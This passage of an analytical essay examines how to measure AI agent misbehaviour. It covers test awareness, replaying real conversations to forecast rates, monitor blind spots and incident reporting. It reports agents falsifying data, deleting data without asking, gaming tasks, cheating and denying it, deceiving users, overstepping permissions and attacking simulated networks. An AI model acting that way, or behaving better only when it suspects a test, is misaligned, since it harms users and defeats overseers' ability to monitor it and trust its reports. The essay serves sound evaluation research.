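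A model's behaviour therefore depends partly on the setting it believes it is in. The resulting error could go in either direction, since a model that expects to be graded may behave better than usual, and one that thinks nobody real can get hurt may behave worse. AISI named this as the main limitation of its September simulation, in which Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as simulated, we can infer little about the real world from the 29.2%. However, AISI points out that in earlier incidents other companies' models had called parts of a real environment simulated before they overstepped.

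Western Sydney University's opinion article *AI systems can easily lie and deceive us* says that models whose reasoning shows awareness of being tested tend to misbehave less. This is weak evidence that the awareness reduces misbehavior, because the scenarios that look most like tests probably also differ from the others in the kind of misbehavior they encourage.

Apollo found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of its samples from Astra, and in 50.6% when Astra reasoned for longest. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. A rough calculation suggests this is slightly too pessimistic about the falsified data. Suppose Astra never falsified data when it suspected a test, and suspected one in half the runs. Its rate in the other half would then be 0.34%, compared with 0.17% across all runs, and still about a hundredth of Sol's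 36%. Astra's rate when it did not suspect a test could match Sol's only if it suspected one in 99.5% of runs. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody knows how often that happens.

It would be better to give a model the same task with and without the signs of a test, and compare its behaviour. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) use this kind of design. They vary twelve features of a model's environment, six strategic and six not, and fit a statistical model to estimate how much each contributes to unsanctioned behaviour. They also guard against circular analysis, in which researchers pick scenarios because models misbehaved there and then present the misbehaviour as a finding. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges a related criticism of earlier work, that people found the alarming behaviour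 by deliberately searching for it. Such a search can prove that a behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid most signs of a test by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, without names or account details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model checks these replies for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what the model has done. The share of bad replies serves as the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same checks on live conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

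The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, cover only banned content, such as some sexual material. On those types alone, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests and about 50% for random guessing.

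Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this overstates how accurate the predictions were. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. A stricter test is to compare replay with simply assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know in advance which ones those will be.

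The worst miss concerned an unwanted shortcut called "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. This splits the error into two parts:

**forecast / live rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / live rate)**

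The first part is a composition effect, because people may ask a new model different things. The second is a setting effect, because the model and the conversations are the same and only the simulated surroundings differ from the live product. The setting accounted for most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic surroundings, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even a careful copy of the real setting can produce an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 20 for a particular behaviour, probably because the model's tools don't respond as they would in live use.

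The setting also changes within live use. In many categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more over the weeks one model was in service than it changed when a new model replaced it. OpenAI kept updating its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in setting may have caused some of this variation.

OpenAI's system card extends the method to agents that use tools by replaying coding tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had both Astra and Sol complete the final step of each, so every task served as its own control. A monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra had 53% fewer flagged attempts, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 30% to 69%.

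Test awareness appeared in 9.6% of Astra's attempts and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original work, which several models had done in real use. Excluding tasks in which either model showed test awareness slightly increases Astra's advantage, to 57%.

A more serious problem is that Astra's misbehaviour may be less likely to be recorded. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and it warns in the same system card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, Astra's true rate of misbehaviour was no lower than Sol's. OpenAI could check this by having people examine what both models did in a random sample of unflagged tasks, but incidents are so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

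Outsiders cannot easily repeat any of this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies usually cannot share private conversations with them. But Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on a public collection of chats were weaker but still useful.

### Where the comparison with patients fails

A thousand patients are a thousand different people, whereas a thousand runs of one model are closer to one person in the same situation a thousand times. More runs give a more precise rate for that model in that scenario, but say nothing about other models and little about other scenarios. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* runs come in groups of *m* similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group, they are worth only

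**n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

independent runs. Suppose 48 runs of Astra covered six scenarios eight times each, with a correlation of 0.5. They would be worth about 11 independent runs, and a gap between 29% and 6% could then be chance. A fault in a model also appears in every copy at once, so the number of incidents can jump in a way that a large group of patients would hardly ever produce.

AI models are replaced too quickly for long follow-ups. The Camberwell researchers traced people's convictions over decades, but OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and AISI was already reporting tests of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in early December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, so Sol's rate of completed attacks would have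 been a poor guide to the models that followed.

People who run AI systems also choose settings based on known risk, as doctors do when they send the patients they consider most dangerous to locked wards. OpenAI added monitoring for misbehaviour whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools. AISI tightened its security after July and says it ran the December tests with the internet off (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Agents in those tests could not have attacked real people online, whatever their inclinations, so a fall in such incidents at AISI between July and December would not be evidence of better-behaved models.

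AI incidents can be recorded much better than violence by discharged patients, because a developer can log everything its agents do. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out, and found no further cases as severe as its four incidents. Interviews uncovered a great deal of unrecorded violence among discharged patients, but interviewing the models would not have been enough, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

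### What an incident report needs to include

METR, which evaluates AI models, maintains a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It has 44 cases so far in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's tests, 24 from public documents and two from anonymous companies. The list leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR uses a language model to score each incident for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived people. In 25 cases the agent did both. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

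The list is useful for learning what agents do, but not for comparing models. Thirteen incidents involve Anthropic's Mythos Preview and seven involve its Opus 4.7, and all twenty come from documents that Anthropic chose to publish. A company that published nothing would have no incidents on the list. METR also warns that many of the public accounts are too brief to grade or interpret easily.

AISI was more thorough about its December test. It disclosed that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that the network had automatic defences but no security staff to respond, and that a configuration error had given the models more access at the start than it intended. An incident report should have the same kind of detail:

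- the exact model and version, and the safeguards that were on
- the wording of the task and its limits, and whether a permitted solution existed
- the agent's tools, permissions and internet access
- whether a person was watching, and who or what answered the agent's questions
- any sign that the agent thought it was in a test
- how investigators found the incident, and how many similar runs they checked

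With the first five, a researcher could recreate the setting and run other models in it. The last is needed to calculate a rate. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and listed only the cases it considered most interesting. To compare those 100 with another tester's results, a researcher would need to know how many runs METR had examined.
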